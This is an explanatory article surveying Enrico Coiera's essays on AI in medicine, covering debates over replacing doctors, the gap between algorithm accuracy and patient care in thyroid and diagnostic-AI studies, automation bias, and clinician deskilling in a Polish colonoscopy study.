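# Enrico Coiera's essays on the future of medicine and clinicians in the age of AI

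## Who is Enrico Coiera, and does he think AI will replace doctors?

Enrico Coiera is an Australian doctor and computer scientist who directs the Centre for Health Informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney. Health informatics is the study of how medical knowledge and patient information move through a health system, and of the software that moves them. Coiera graduated in medicine from the University of Sydney in 1982, according to the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). He then began a master's degree in biomedical engineering "because nobody would teach a doctor how to use a computer", as he put it in Macquarie University's *Macquarie healthcare pioneer honoured for international leadership in AI and health informatics* (2025). By 1990 he had a computer science doctorate on AI. He spent most of the following decade at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Bristol, working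 to add AI to the company's patient monitors. After returning to Sydney he founded the centre, which moved to Macquarie in 2014. He also founded the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AAAiH), and his profile at Macquarie University lists a third national policy roadmap for AI in health care, dated July 2026.

Coiera has long been a critic of his own field. In "Artificial intelligence in medicine", a 1996 viewpoint for the field's American journal, he reviewed 25 years of research and wrote that it had attracted many of the best computer scientists but had not succeeded, judged by its effect on how doctors practise. Much of the recent work had shifted to problems where medicine and computer science happen to meet, and he urged researchers to work on problems central to medical practice instead. In his 2019 *Lancet Oncology* essay "On algorithms, machines, and medicine",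 he was still stressing the difference between a clever program and a useful one.

### The kinds of AI in question

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician on a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. Older systems follow rules written by experts, such as one that warns a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Coiera, Maureen Baker and Farah Magrabi observed in *First compute no harm* (2017) that such systems can explain their advice by pointing to the rule.

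Machine learning programs learn from past cases instead of following written rules. A developer feeds the program thousands of cases with known answers, and the program adjusts itself until its output matches them. In an interview with Georgia Gowing, *No hologram doctors any time soon* (2022), Coiera gave the example of an algorithm that learns to tell healthy lungs from cancerous ones using 20,000 x-rays of each. Most such programs today are neural networks, large webs of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The network stores what it has learned in those strengths, so nobody can read off the reason for a particular answer. If the past cases leave out a group of patients, the program will probably work badly for that group.

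Generative AI produces text or images on request. It includes the large language models behind chatbots, which developers train on billions of words to model how people write. Peace Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2023) quotes Coiera telling a forum in February 2023 that ChatGPT is "a great storyteller but it's not a truth teller". He meant that ChatGPT isn't knowledgeable but often gets things right because it has absorbed how people talk about them. His description was fair for the models of early 2023, but it is a poor guide to those of 2026.

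When Coiera wrote most of his work on the future of doctors, the AI in clinics mostly did one narrow job, such as screening laboratory results or images. Medical chatbots did little more than sort patients by their symptoms.

### "The fate of medicine in the time of AI"

*The Lancet* published this essay on 11 October 2018. Coiera opens by asking what it means to be a doctor, whether doctors are still practising medicine once a machine knows the diagnosis, treatment and prognosis better than they do, and whether the person whose hand they hold would still take comfort from their words. AMICOR's blog post *Medicine AI* (2018) reproduces these questions and the lines that follow them. Coiera supposes that the superior machine has already arrived and asks what would be left for the doctor.

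Coiera writes that it "remains hard to predict" when AI will outreason human beings. He says the truth is "much less clear" than predictions that this will happen soon or, at the extreme, that whole disciplines such as radiology or dermatology will disappear. He compares AI to a Rorschach inkblot because people see their own technological dreams or anxieties in it.

The comparison is about the forecasters, and it helps explain how clever people could look at the same software in 2018 and foresee either a golden age or mass redundancy. It is also a decent reason to distrust people who confidently predict dates. But it can't show that any particular forecast is wrong, because an anxious forecaster may still be right.

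Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the most famous forecast of this kind in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* points out that this had not happened seven years later. But Hinton had conflated a claim about accuracy with a claim about jobs, and the claim about accuracy has held up much better. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol counts more accurate reading of medical images as AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and says that randomised trials have confirmed it.

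### Why he expects doctors to stay in work

Coiera gave his own answer most plainly in interviews and talks. In *Fearing medical AI for the wrong reasons*, a 2017 or 2018 interview with The Medical Republic, he said diagnosis is "just one day" in a patient's passage through health care. Most of the work comes afterward, so a machine that diagnoses well takes over only a small part of what clinicians do. He also argued that there is a huge unmet need for care, and that if medicine cured the top ten diseases, clinicians would turn to the next ten.

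Coiera still expects the job to change. At a symposium in Auckland in March 2019, he said that technology would "completely transform" clinical practice within 20 years (McBeth, 2019, *AI to "completely transform" healthcare*). He asked the audience to imagine an AI as a member of their multidisciplinary team, the group of specialists, nurses and others who plan a patient's care together. He said that humans and machines would complement each other, and that ethical decisions would be "the ones we own". He also pointed to a change already under way in London, where young and healthy people were leaving their general practitioners for Babylon Health, an AI-powered service. The old practices kept the chronically ill, so their doctors' daily work changed even though software had not replaced them.

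In DaMassa's interview that summer, *Why I'm Not Buying Healthcare's AI Hype…Yet*, Coiera asked developers to design "human-machine systems" rather than algorithms. In September 2019 he addressed the question of replacement in a TEDx talk at Macquarie, *Will AI mean we no longer need doctors?* His later statements are blunter. He told Gowing in 2022 that AI "will assist, not replace", and at the 2023 forum he called the idea that AI would put doctors out of work "nonsense".

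In that same 2023 conversation, though, he said that AI was already replacing some of the people who read mammograms (breast x-rays). Most mammograms are normal, and human readers are hard to find. The software can discard the obviously normal ones and leave the rest for a person and the AI to read together. So he thinks machines will take over tasks, some of them completely, but doctors will still have more than enough to do.

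The argument from unmet need is incomplete, because the work of treating patients who now go without care won't necessarily go to doctors. If software could manage most people's diabetes at almost no cost, the queue of untreated patients would shrink without creating any jobs. The argument works only if a good share of the care that people now lack is care that machines can't give.

### Could machines make doctors obsolete?

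*Could artificial intelligence make doctors obsolete?* (2019), by Goldhahn, Rampton and Spinas, is a debate about whether there is such care. The *BMJ* ran it in 2018, and a Swiss medical journal reprinted it. In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley names the two camps. Substitutionists think advanced AI will eventually make doctors obsolete, and extensionists think it will extend what doctors can do.

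Jörg Goldhahn, of ETH Zurich, took the substitutionist side. He argued that machines may not yet be better than doctors at everything, but that the obstacles are technical rather than fundamental. Machines can keep up with the medical literature, which no doctor can do, and AI could cost less than training more staff at a time when demand for doctors is outrunning supply. He also disputed that doctors' relationships with patients give them an advantage. Patients may well trust a machine that has no conflict of interest. Many of them, particularly younger people with minor complaints, simply want the right diagnosis and a treatment that works, and some would rather deal with a robot in embarrassing situations. He even claimed that conversational software can guide people through the end of life, but he cites a research project's grant listing, which is no evidence that the software works.

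Vanessa Rampton and Giatgen Spinas replied that machines will never replace physicians entirely. They cited the Harvard professor Francis Peabody, who wrote in 1927 that a doctor has to see the case of heart-valve disease in the second bed on the left as Henry Jones, who lies awake worrying about his wife and children. Illness, they argued, is an ill-defined problem. Symptoms with no identified physical cause are the fifth most common reason for Americans to visit a doctor, and patients ask "Why me?", which can't be answered by measurement. Most fundamentally, they argued that doctors can care about patients because both are mortal and vulnerable to illness, whereas a computer doesn't care about anything, however well it imitates concern.

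Even if that last point is true, it doesn't settle who will have a job. Patients might agree that the machine feels nothing and choose it anyway because it is quicker or more often right. Rampton and Spinas concede that people can behave kindly while remaining emotionally disengaged. How much patients mind a machine's lack of feeling matters more in practice, and that seems to depend on how ill they are. Pearls and Irritations' *Reclaiming care in the age of AI* (2025) cites surveys finding that patients grow less comfortable with AI as the clinical stakes rise. For now, that supports Goldhahn's view for minor illnesses such as sore throats and his opponents' view for serious ones such as cancer.

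Coiera reaches the extensionist conclusion by a different argument, which doesn't depend on there being something machines can never do. In 2017 he and his co-authors wrote that the point at which humans leave the decision loop entirely "will vary by task and setting", and that tests of safety, effectiveness and acceptability should help decide when it has come. Goldhahn could have agreed with that. They disagree over decisions such as withdrawing aggressive treatment from a dying patient. Goldhahn thinks software can simulate even the ethical side of clinical reasoning. Coiera wants a person to be responsible for the decision, even if the software could produce the same answer.

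### Where the saved time goes

Coiera also forecast in 2022 that AI would give health professionals more time for patients by assisting them. Topol had popularized this hope with his 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, and he still holds it in 2026. The philosophers Sparrow and Hatherley think it is naive (*High hopes for "Deep Medicine"?*, 2020).

Sparrow and Hatherley's argument starts from who controls the time AI saves. A for-profit clinic can use an hour saved on paperwork to see more paying patients. A public hospital is under pressure to cut costs, and it also has a more respectable reason to fill the hour, its duty to treat people who are still waiting. Managers will tend to optimise minutes per patient because they can measure them easily and can hardly measure care at all. Topol knew about this risk and hoped that doctors would organise against it. Sparrow and Hatherley answer that American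 doctors failed to stop managed care in the 1990s and bad electronic records in the 2000s, and that AI will arrive with surveillance of doctors' performance and a loss of valued skills, which will leave the profession poorly placed to win political fights.

They also doubt that the hour will appear at all. Electronic records made it easier to write data down, which led to demand for more of it. A doctor who wants to remain the authority on treatment has to check what the AI says, and that takes attention away from the patient. If the doctor doesn't check, the patient may start to see the doctor as the AI's handmaiden, and it is hard to feel cared for by someone who isn't making the decisions.

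Some of Sparrow and Hatherley's argument has dated. They thought software would still find it very hard to follow a real consultation, with its accents and body language, but clinics now use digital scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier, cited in Pearls and Irritations, 70% of clinicians expected AI to save them time over the next two to three years. But the economic argument doesn't depend on how good the software is, and clinicians' expectation of saving time isn't evidence of how that time will be used. Sparrow and Hatherley base their prediction on incentives and history, so measurements could still refute it.

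The prediction is especially awkward for Coiera because his own argument from unmet need supports it. If vast numbers of people can't get care, a decent health system should spend the hours AI frees on them. He can argue that AI will leave doctors busy because so many patients are waiting, or that it will give them more time for each patient, but it is hard to see how both could be fully true.

### The challenge from 2026

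*Flight rules for clinical AI* keeps the idea of AI as a colleague, describing the software as a "digital copilot" and the clinician as the pilot-in-command, who stays accountable for the overall judgement. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors challenged the premise in *JAMA*, arguing that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to catch its errors tends to make the result worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. One suspected cause is that experts override advice even when told it is more accurate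 than they are. Another is deskilling, in which clinicians lose their own ability by handing the task to a machine.

OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians who worked through 302 of them. Emanuel and his co-authors also list recommending treatments and managing chronic disease among the things that language models now do better than doctors, which is more damaging to the "just one day" argument. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. Adjusting insulin is part of the work that follows diagnosis, where Coiera had told clinicians they didn't have much to worry about.

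There are reasons to discount the *JAMA* essay somewhat. Most of its evidence comes from simulated consultations, and in one comparison the doctors had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would have in practice. One co-author runs an AI health company, and another has investments in that company and in OpenAI. Still, the finding about mixed teams is a serious problem for the assumption that a human plus a machine must beat the machine alone. Coiera's rule that the human's exit should vary by task is compatible with this finding, but his picture of humans and machines complementing each other now holds only for tasks where the human still adds something.

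John Lantos, an American pediatrician and bioethicist, suggests that AI could be better than doctors at helping patients understand their illness, a part of the job that nearly everyone had reserved for people. In *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding*, he describes learning that he had runs of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. His cardiologists offered a pacemaker, an implantable defibrillator or drugs, but weren't very clear about which would suit him. He asked ChatGPT to explain his prognosis as an optimist would and then as a pessimist would, questioned both versions at his own pace, and found it more helpful than the doctors. He concludes that if his experience is typical, AI will be "both the brains and the heart" of medicine, and doctors will be the technicians who insert the stents.

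This reverses the usual division of labour, including the one in Coiera's *Lancet* questions, where the machine has the knowledge and the doctor comforts the patient. It is also one man's story, and Lantos is an unusual patient because he is a physician who knew what to ask and could judge the answers. He departs from this conclusion in *After the Aura* (May 2026), where he writes that an algorithm cannot help a frightened person face an uncertain decision steadily enough to make it, and that doctors will become interpreters who know enough medicine to disagree with the AI in front of the patient. That is close to Coiera's team, but with a harder job for its human member. The two posts are difficult to reconcile, because the chatbot had done roughly that for Lantos, helping a frightened man think through an uncertain decision. His doctors, rather than the chatbot, decided to burn away the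 scar tissue in his heart, although they had not found a source for the arrhythmia.

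## Why is an accurate algorithm not the same as good care?

"On algorithms, machines, and medicine", Coiera's two-page comment on a new study of thyroid cancer, appeared in *The Lancet Oncology* in February 2019. It opens with the old saying that the map is not the territory, and Coiera writes that, in the same way, "an algorithm is never the care that is given". He counts neural networks, guidelines and treatment protocols as models, which capture only some aspects of a messier reality. A thyroid program can be right about a scan but have no information about the patient, who may be 84, have a failing heart and not want an operation, so somebody still has to get from the program's output to a decision about her.

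The fact that algorithms simplify doesn't show that doctors do better. Coiera counts guidelines as models, and a doctor's idea of a patient is a model too, often a hasty one. Simplification shows only that an algorithm's output differs from a decision, and that testing the output doesn't test the decision. How much that matters depends on the disease, and thyroid cancer suits Coiera's case very well.

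### The thyroid study

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosis of thyroid cancer using deep convolutional neural network models*, trained a neural network to recognise cancer on ultrasound images of the thyroid, a gland in the neck. They used about 312,000 images from some 43,000 people at Tianjin Cancer Hospital in China. They then tested the network on other patients from Tianjin and two outside hospitals, and compared it with six skilled radiologists. The study was retrospective, using scans the hospitals had made between 2012 and 2018, so no patient's treatment depended on what the network found.

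Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it clears. On the Tianjin patients, the network had a sensitivity of 93.4%, compared with 96.9% for the radiologists (p=0.003). Its specificity was 86.1%, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists (p<0.0001). The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no true difference.

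Li and colleagues call the two sensitivities similar, and Coiera also writes that the network found about as many cancers as the radiologists did. The gap is small but probably not due to chance, and the radiologists missed fewer than half as many cancers as the network did.

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, 100 of them have cancer, and the Tianjin percentages apply.

- The network finds 93 of the cancers and raises about 125 false alarms.
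- The radiologists find 97 and raise about 365.

About 43% of the people the network flags have cancer, compared with about 21% of those the radiologists flag. Choosing the network means missing about four more cancers and sparing about 240 healthy people a false alarm. The unrounded figures give 69 false alarms avoided for each extra cancer missed.

Nobody can tell from the percentages alone whether that is a good exchange. A suspicious scan usually leads to a biopsy, in which a doctor takes cells from the lump with a needle. If biopsies are quick and safe and a missed cancer is likely to kill, the radiologists are the better choice. If the clinic has a three-month queue for biopsies, 240 unnecessary ones will delay the diagnosis of people who do have cancer. It also matters whether a patient whose cancer the network misses will come back for another scan next year.

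The answer also depends on how many of the patients have cancer. If only 10 of the 1,000 had it, as might happen when a clinic scans people without symptoms, the network would avoid about 755 false alarms for each extra cancer missed. If 500 had it, the network would avoid fewer than eight. A sensible doctor could adopt the network in the first case and refuse it in the second, even though its accuracy is the same in both.

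### Cancers that are better left unfound

Many thyroid cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, so the example is wrong to treat every cancer found as a success. Doctors call finding such a disease overdiagnosis. Citing his own *Lancet Oncology* essay, Coiera (2019) writes in *The Last Mile* that doctors both overdiagnose and overtreat thyroid cancer. He concludes that medicine needs subtler and less aggressive ways of managing it, and not necessarily better diagnoses.

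Li and colleagues start from the same problem, attributing the steady rise in thyroid cancer to sensitive imaging and noting that advanced cancers have increased only marginally. But their study can't separate the harmless cancers from the dangerous ones. If the network flags a lump and a pathologist confirms that it is cancer, the detection counts as correct whether the cancer would have killed the patient in five years or caused no harm for forty. If two of the four extra cancers the radiologists found were harmless, those two patients might have been better off with the network, which missed them.

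Coiera is a little hard on the network here. Its advantage was in specificity, and a health system that tests and treats thyroids too much could use a program that sends fewer healthy people for biopsies. But the network can't help a patient with a harmless cancer, because its developers trained it to find cancer of any kind. Learning which cancers to leave alone would take years of following patients who didn't have surgery.

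### The last mile

That November, Coiera generalised the argument in *The Last Mile*. He divides the development of a medical AI system into three stages. In the first mile, developers gather, label and clean the data. In the middle mile, they build algorithms and test how well each performs on those data. In the last mile, they use the system in a clinic and find out whether patients do better. Most research concentrates on technical success, and Coiera wanted more of it to address the last mile, because "AI does not do anything on its own".

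One reason is that a correct output improves a patient's health only if several later steps also succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program flags 93% of the patients who need treatment, doctors act on 80% of the flags, 90% of those patients turn up, and the treatment helps half of them. The program then helps about 33% of the patients who need treatment. Raising its sensitivity to 97% increases that figure to 35%. Persuading doctors to act on 90% of the flags, without changing the algorithm, increases it to 38%.

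The usual score for an algorithm can also leave out what matters to a clinic. Most diagnostic programs produce a number for each patient, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that number raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The usual score, the area under the curve (AUC), summarises performance across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Coiera objects that a clinic may only want to work in one part of that range.

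The thyroid network's AUC, for example, was 0.947 at Tianjin, 0.912 at a hospital in Jilin and 0.908 at one in Weihai, which looks like a modest decline. The table applies each hospital's results to the same hypothetical 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer.

| Hospital | Cancers missed: network | Cancers missed: radiologists | False alarms: network | False alarms: radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
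| Tianjin | 7 | 3 | 125 | 365 |
| Jilin | 16 | 7 | 118 | 386 |
| Weihai | 15 | 11 | 110 | 283 |

At outside hospitals, the network missed more than twice as many cancers. At Jilin, it avoided only 31 false alarms for each extra missed cancer, rather than 69. The Jilin test had only 154 patients, so its figures are rough, and the gap in sensitivity between the network and the radiologists at Weihai could easily be due to chance. Still, false alarms fell slightly at both hospitals while missed cancers rose, which suggests that the alarm level was too high for the new patients. Lowering it might recover some of the missed cancers. Coiera calls this sort of adjustment calibration, and a hospital can't do it without checking the program on its own patients.

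Another thyroid program clearly outperformed expert radiologists only at the hospital that supplied its training images. *Diagnosis of thyroid nodules on ultrasonography by a deep convolutional neural network* describes networks trained on 13,560 images from Severance Hospital in South Korea. There, the best combination of networks had an AUC of 0.932, against 0.840 for the radiologists. At three other hospitals, the difference was not significant. Two of those tests used only 200 images each, so they could have missed a modest advantage, but a buyer who had seen only the Severance result would have expected far too much.

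A program that suits a hospital today may not suit it next year, because seasons and populations change and new diseases can appear. Coiera adds that a program can also look worse because it works. If a program predicts which patients will collapse overnight, nurses may watch those patients closely and prevent most of the collapses, which makes the predictions look wrong in the records. Recalibrating the program on those records could then cause it to underestimate the risk to similar patients.

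Good care also depends on the organisation using the algorithm. Coiera describes a hospital as a network of people, processes and technologies, and no two are the same. McBeth reported that he told his Auckland audience in 2019 that one AI system, given identical data, can produce different results depending on where it is used. That isn't literally true of a fixed program like the thyroid network, which will give the same answer to the same image anywhere. But the images it receives and what people do with its answers vary from place to place. The same flag might reach a surgeon within the hour at one hospital and sit in an unread inbox at another.

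A hospital buying AI has to ask whether the product suits its intended use, patients and staff, which a published accuracy figure can't show. Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Walk. Run*, want national guidance on procurement and local calibration. Coiera had gone further in 2019, arguing that developers should build AI inside the organisations that will use it, testing and changing it as they go.

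### A stronger machine

The thyroid network produces one kind of answer from one kind of image. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) works through a whole case, so it is a harder test for Coiera's argument. *Science* published a peer-reviewed study of it on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

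In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system under test starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A gatekeeper program holds the full case and releases only what the system asks for. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. A third program, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the true one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as correct. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would cost.

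MAI-DxO was right on about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80% of a separate set of emergency department cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the journal cases, doctors who could look things up were right about 36% of the time, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system also chose tests with lower estimated costs than the physicians did.

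MAI-DxO works by having one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, one picks up to three tests per round, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks costs and one checks the work. 凤凰网 describes a patient who had been falling for months, with weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered several tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an old gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, then ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

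The gap between a machine's output and what a clinician must do remains, but it is much narrower than when Coiera wrote in 2019. The thyroid network labels an image and leaves every later step to the doctor, while MAI-DxO decides what to find out next and whether it is worth the money. Other systems also handle treatment. Nature Asia's *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル* (2026) reports that two of them, MIRA and Google's AMIE, did at least as well as physicians across several stages of managing a patient.

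The scurvy case also shows where his argument is weakest. "We need better management rather than better diagnosis" is true of diseases that doctors find too often, such as a small thyroid cancer in an old man, but not of diseases they fail to think of, such as scurvy. Once someone thinks of scurvy, the right diagnosis is most of the care, because the treatment is vitamin C, which is cheap and safe.

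Coiera's advice to build AI inside the clinic has also fared badly. Companies build the language models under systems like MAI-DxO outside the clinic, and hospitals can use them without training anything. The setting still matters, though. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the gains in emergency cases were limited. A hospital's system may therefore perform differently after its supplier changes the model, even if the product's name stays the same.

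The comparison with doctors also depends on its setting. In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate, which puts the physicians at about 21% at most. In the 2026 study, the system's score was almost unchanged but the physicians' had risen to 36%, reducing the system's advantage to little more than two to one. The gap is still very large, though general physicians would normally refer patients this puzzling to a specialist.

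A more basic limit is that the journal's cases all end in a diagnosis worth publishing, so the benchmark can't measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The 83% has no matching specificity figure, and specificity is what separated the network from the radiologists in the thyroid example. The simulated patients also never refuse a test, forget their symptoms or wait six weeks for a scan.

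Another study was closer to ordinary hospital practice. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, working from emergency patients' profiles and histories, gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. Adam Rodman, a senior author, says in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that the researchers hadn't cleaned up the data, which weakens the suspicion that these models succeed only on tidy cases. But the model's lead was much smaller than on the journal's puzzles, and the researchers warned that a model could name the right disease and still make unnecessary suggestions.

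Those suggestions matter because a clinician has to act before the diagnosis is known. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found language models very accurate at the final diagnosis but poorer at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that might explain the symptoms. Doctors use that list to decide which tests to order. A model that leaves out a dangerous disease, or adds several unlikely ones, can do harm even if it would eventually have reached the right diagnosis.

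Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will use it and researchers will compare its recommendations with those of doctors. That should show whether it stays accurate when patients ramble and leave things out. Neither the simulation nor this comparison can show whether patients end up healthier, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

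## What happens to clinicians' skill and responsibility when machines advise them?

Coiera's essay "The Price of Artificial Intelligence" appeared in the *Yearbook of Medical Informatics* in 2019. He wanted clinicians to think about the downsides of the changes he expected from AI and who would bear them. He thought that in the short run AI would disrupt clinicians' work more than it would change patients' care.

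AI services such as Babylon Health can also harm patients. If these services attract the young and healthy, who are cheap to look after, traditional practices have less money to treat the older and sicker patients who stay.

Radiologists in many parts of the world earn a fee for each image they read, and Coiera argued that this fee must fall once software can read images cheaply. He wanted health systems to pay for the value of a radiologist's work instead of its volume, though he didn't explain how to measure that value. Automated records also create work for clinicians, who have to review and edit notes whose content they didn't choose. They increase the risk to privacy too, because a recording of a consultation holds more private information than a doctor's notes do.

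The essay is optimistic about skill. Coiera imagined radiologists leaving their reading rooms and becoming diagnostic experts who combine scans with genetic and other results. He worried that clinicians would accept whatever a machine wrote, but he didn't discuss whether they might become worse at work they still have to do, which now looks like a serious omission.

### How good advice leads to errors

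Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without checking properly. It usually starts with reliable advice. Suppose a doctor starts using software that warns her about dangerous prescriptions. In the first week she looks up every warning and finds them all correct. By the third month she has stopped looking them up, which saves time and almost never does harm. She also looks less carefully for problems herself, because she expects the software to warn her.

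Then one day the software doesn't detect a dangerous combination of drugs, and she prescribes it. This is an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. Another day the software wrongly warns her about a safe drug, and she withholds it from a patient who needs it. This is an error of commission, which means acting on bad advice.

Coiera helped run an experiment that measured both errors, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system, and every case included one drug dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal and five as serious.

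In three of the cases the software gave no advice. In another three it correctly warned about the dangerous drug, and in the remaining three it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them in a drug reference built into the system. The table shows how often the students made each error.

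| Software's advice | Missed the dangerous drug | Withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Students did much worse with wrong advice than with no advice, but that isn't a reason to remove the software. Suppose doctors with the same error rates face 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, and the software warns them about 950. They would miss about 491 without the software and about 118 with it (79 of the 950 and 39 of the other 50). Automation bias accounts for only about 14 of the 118, because doctors without software would have missed about 25 of the same 50. At these rates, the software would have to fail to flag about 59% of dangerous prescriptions before doctors missed more with it than without it. The calculation leaves out safe drugs that doctors would withhold after false alarms, which could be a real drawback if false alarms are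 frequent.

Better software won't get rid of the bias. Lyell and colleagues point out that people are even less likely to catch the failures of highly accurate automation. Improving the software is still worth doing, because even if the doctors in the example missed all 50 of the dangers that it overlooked, they would miss only 129 in total.

The students were 24 on average, few had any training in electronic prescribing, and they missed about half of the dangerous drugs without help. Their results are a poor guide to how experienced doctors would behave. The experiment also did not show how trust develops gradually, because the researchers told the students that the alerts were accurate.

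*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer on both counts. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A real product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust, but experience clearly didn't protect the radiologists very well.

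According to Lyell and colleagues, researchers had tried to reduce the bias by training people about it, exposing them to failures and prompting them to verify the advice, all with little success. Some people open the right page of the reference and still don't notice the problem. The students also overrode correct alerts in 8% of cases, sometimes because the patient already took the drug regularly. They had trouble telling good advice from bad, so making them more sceptical of all advice might only have replaced one error with another.

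### Deskilling and the Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling is a decline in the clinician's own ability, whereas automation bias occurs only when there is advice to defer to. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion from software may still read scans well without it. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test how well clinicians perform without the machine.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. These doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

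The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, instead of 145.

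On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That rate was higher than on AI-off days in the same months, but no higher than before the doctors had AI. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare days with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this has happened in published trials.

The study's weak point is that it was observational. Nobody assigned centres at random to receive the software, and there were no comparison centres without it, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection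 rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that busier and more tired doctors may have found less. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for a workload that rose when the AI arrived.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the software to mark a growth instead of searching for it themselves. The distinction matters because a reminder might fix a habit by the next morning, while a lost skill would need retraining.

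The missed growths may also have been the less important ones. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the change as before it (0.063 and 0.062), although these were too rare for a firm conclusion. The study is good evidence that detection fell, but fairly weak evidence that AI was the reason. The researchers call for randomised trials, which could establish whether it was.

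### Which skills can doctors safely give up?

Even if AI did cause the drop, it may not always be worth preventing. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports conference remarks by Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System. He used to worry that young surgeons who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. The technology improved until surgeons rarely needed the old skill, but that would not have helped a patient who needed open surgery in the years between.

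Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, goes further in an interview excerpted in Pakenham-Walsh's *Dr Bot* (2025). She thinks some deskilling is inevitable, and that if AI becomes consistently better at a task, making doctors keep doing it just to preserve their expertise could harm patients. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that a doctor who no longer has to search each frame for growths can give more attention to inspecting the whole bowel and deciding what to do about them. They compare this to what happened with calculators and autopilot.

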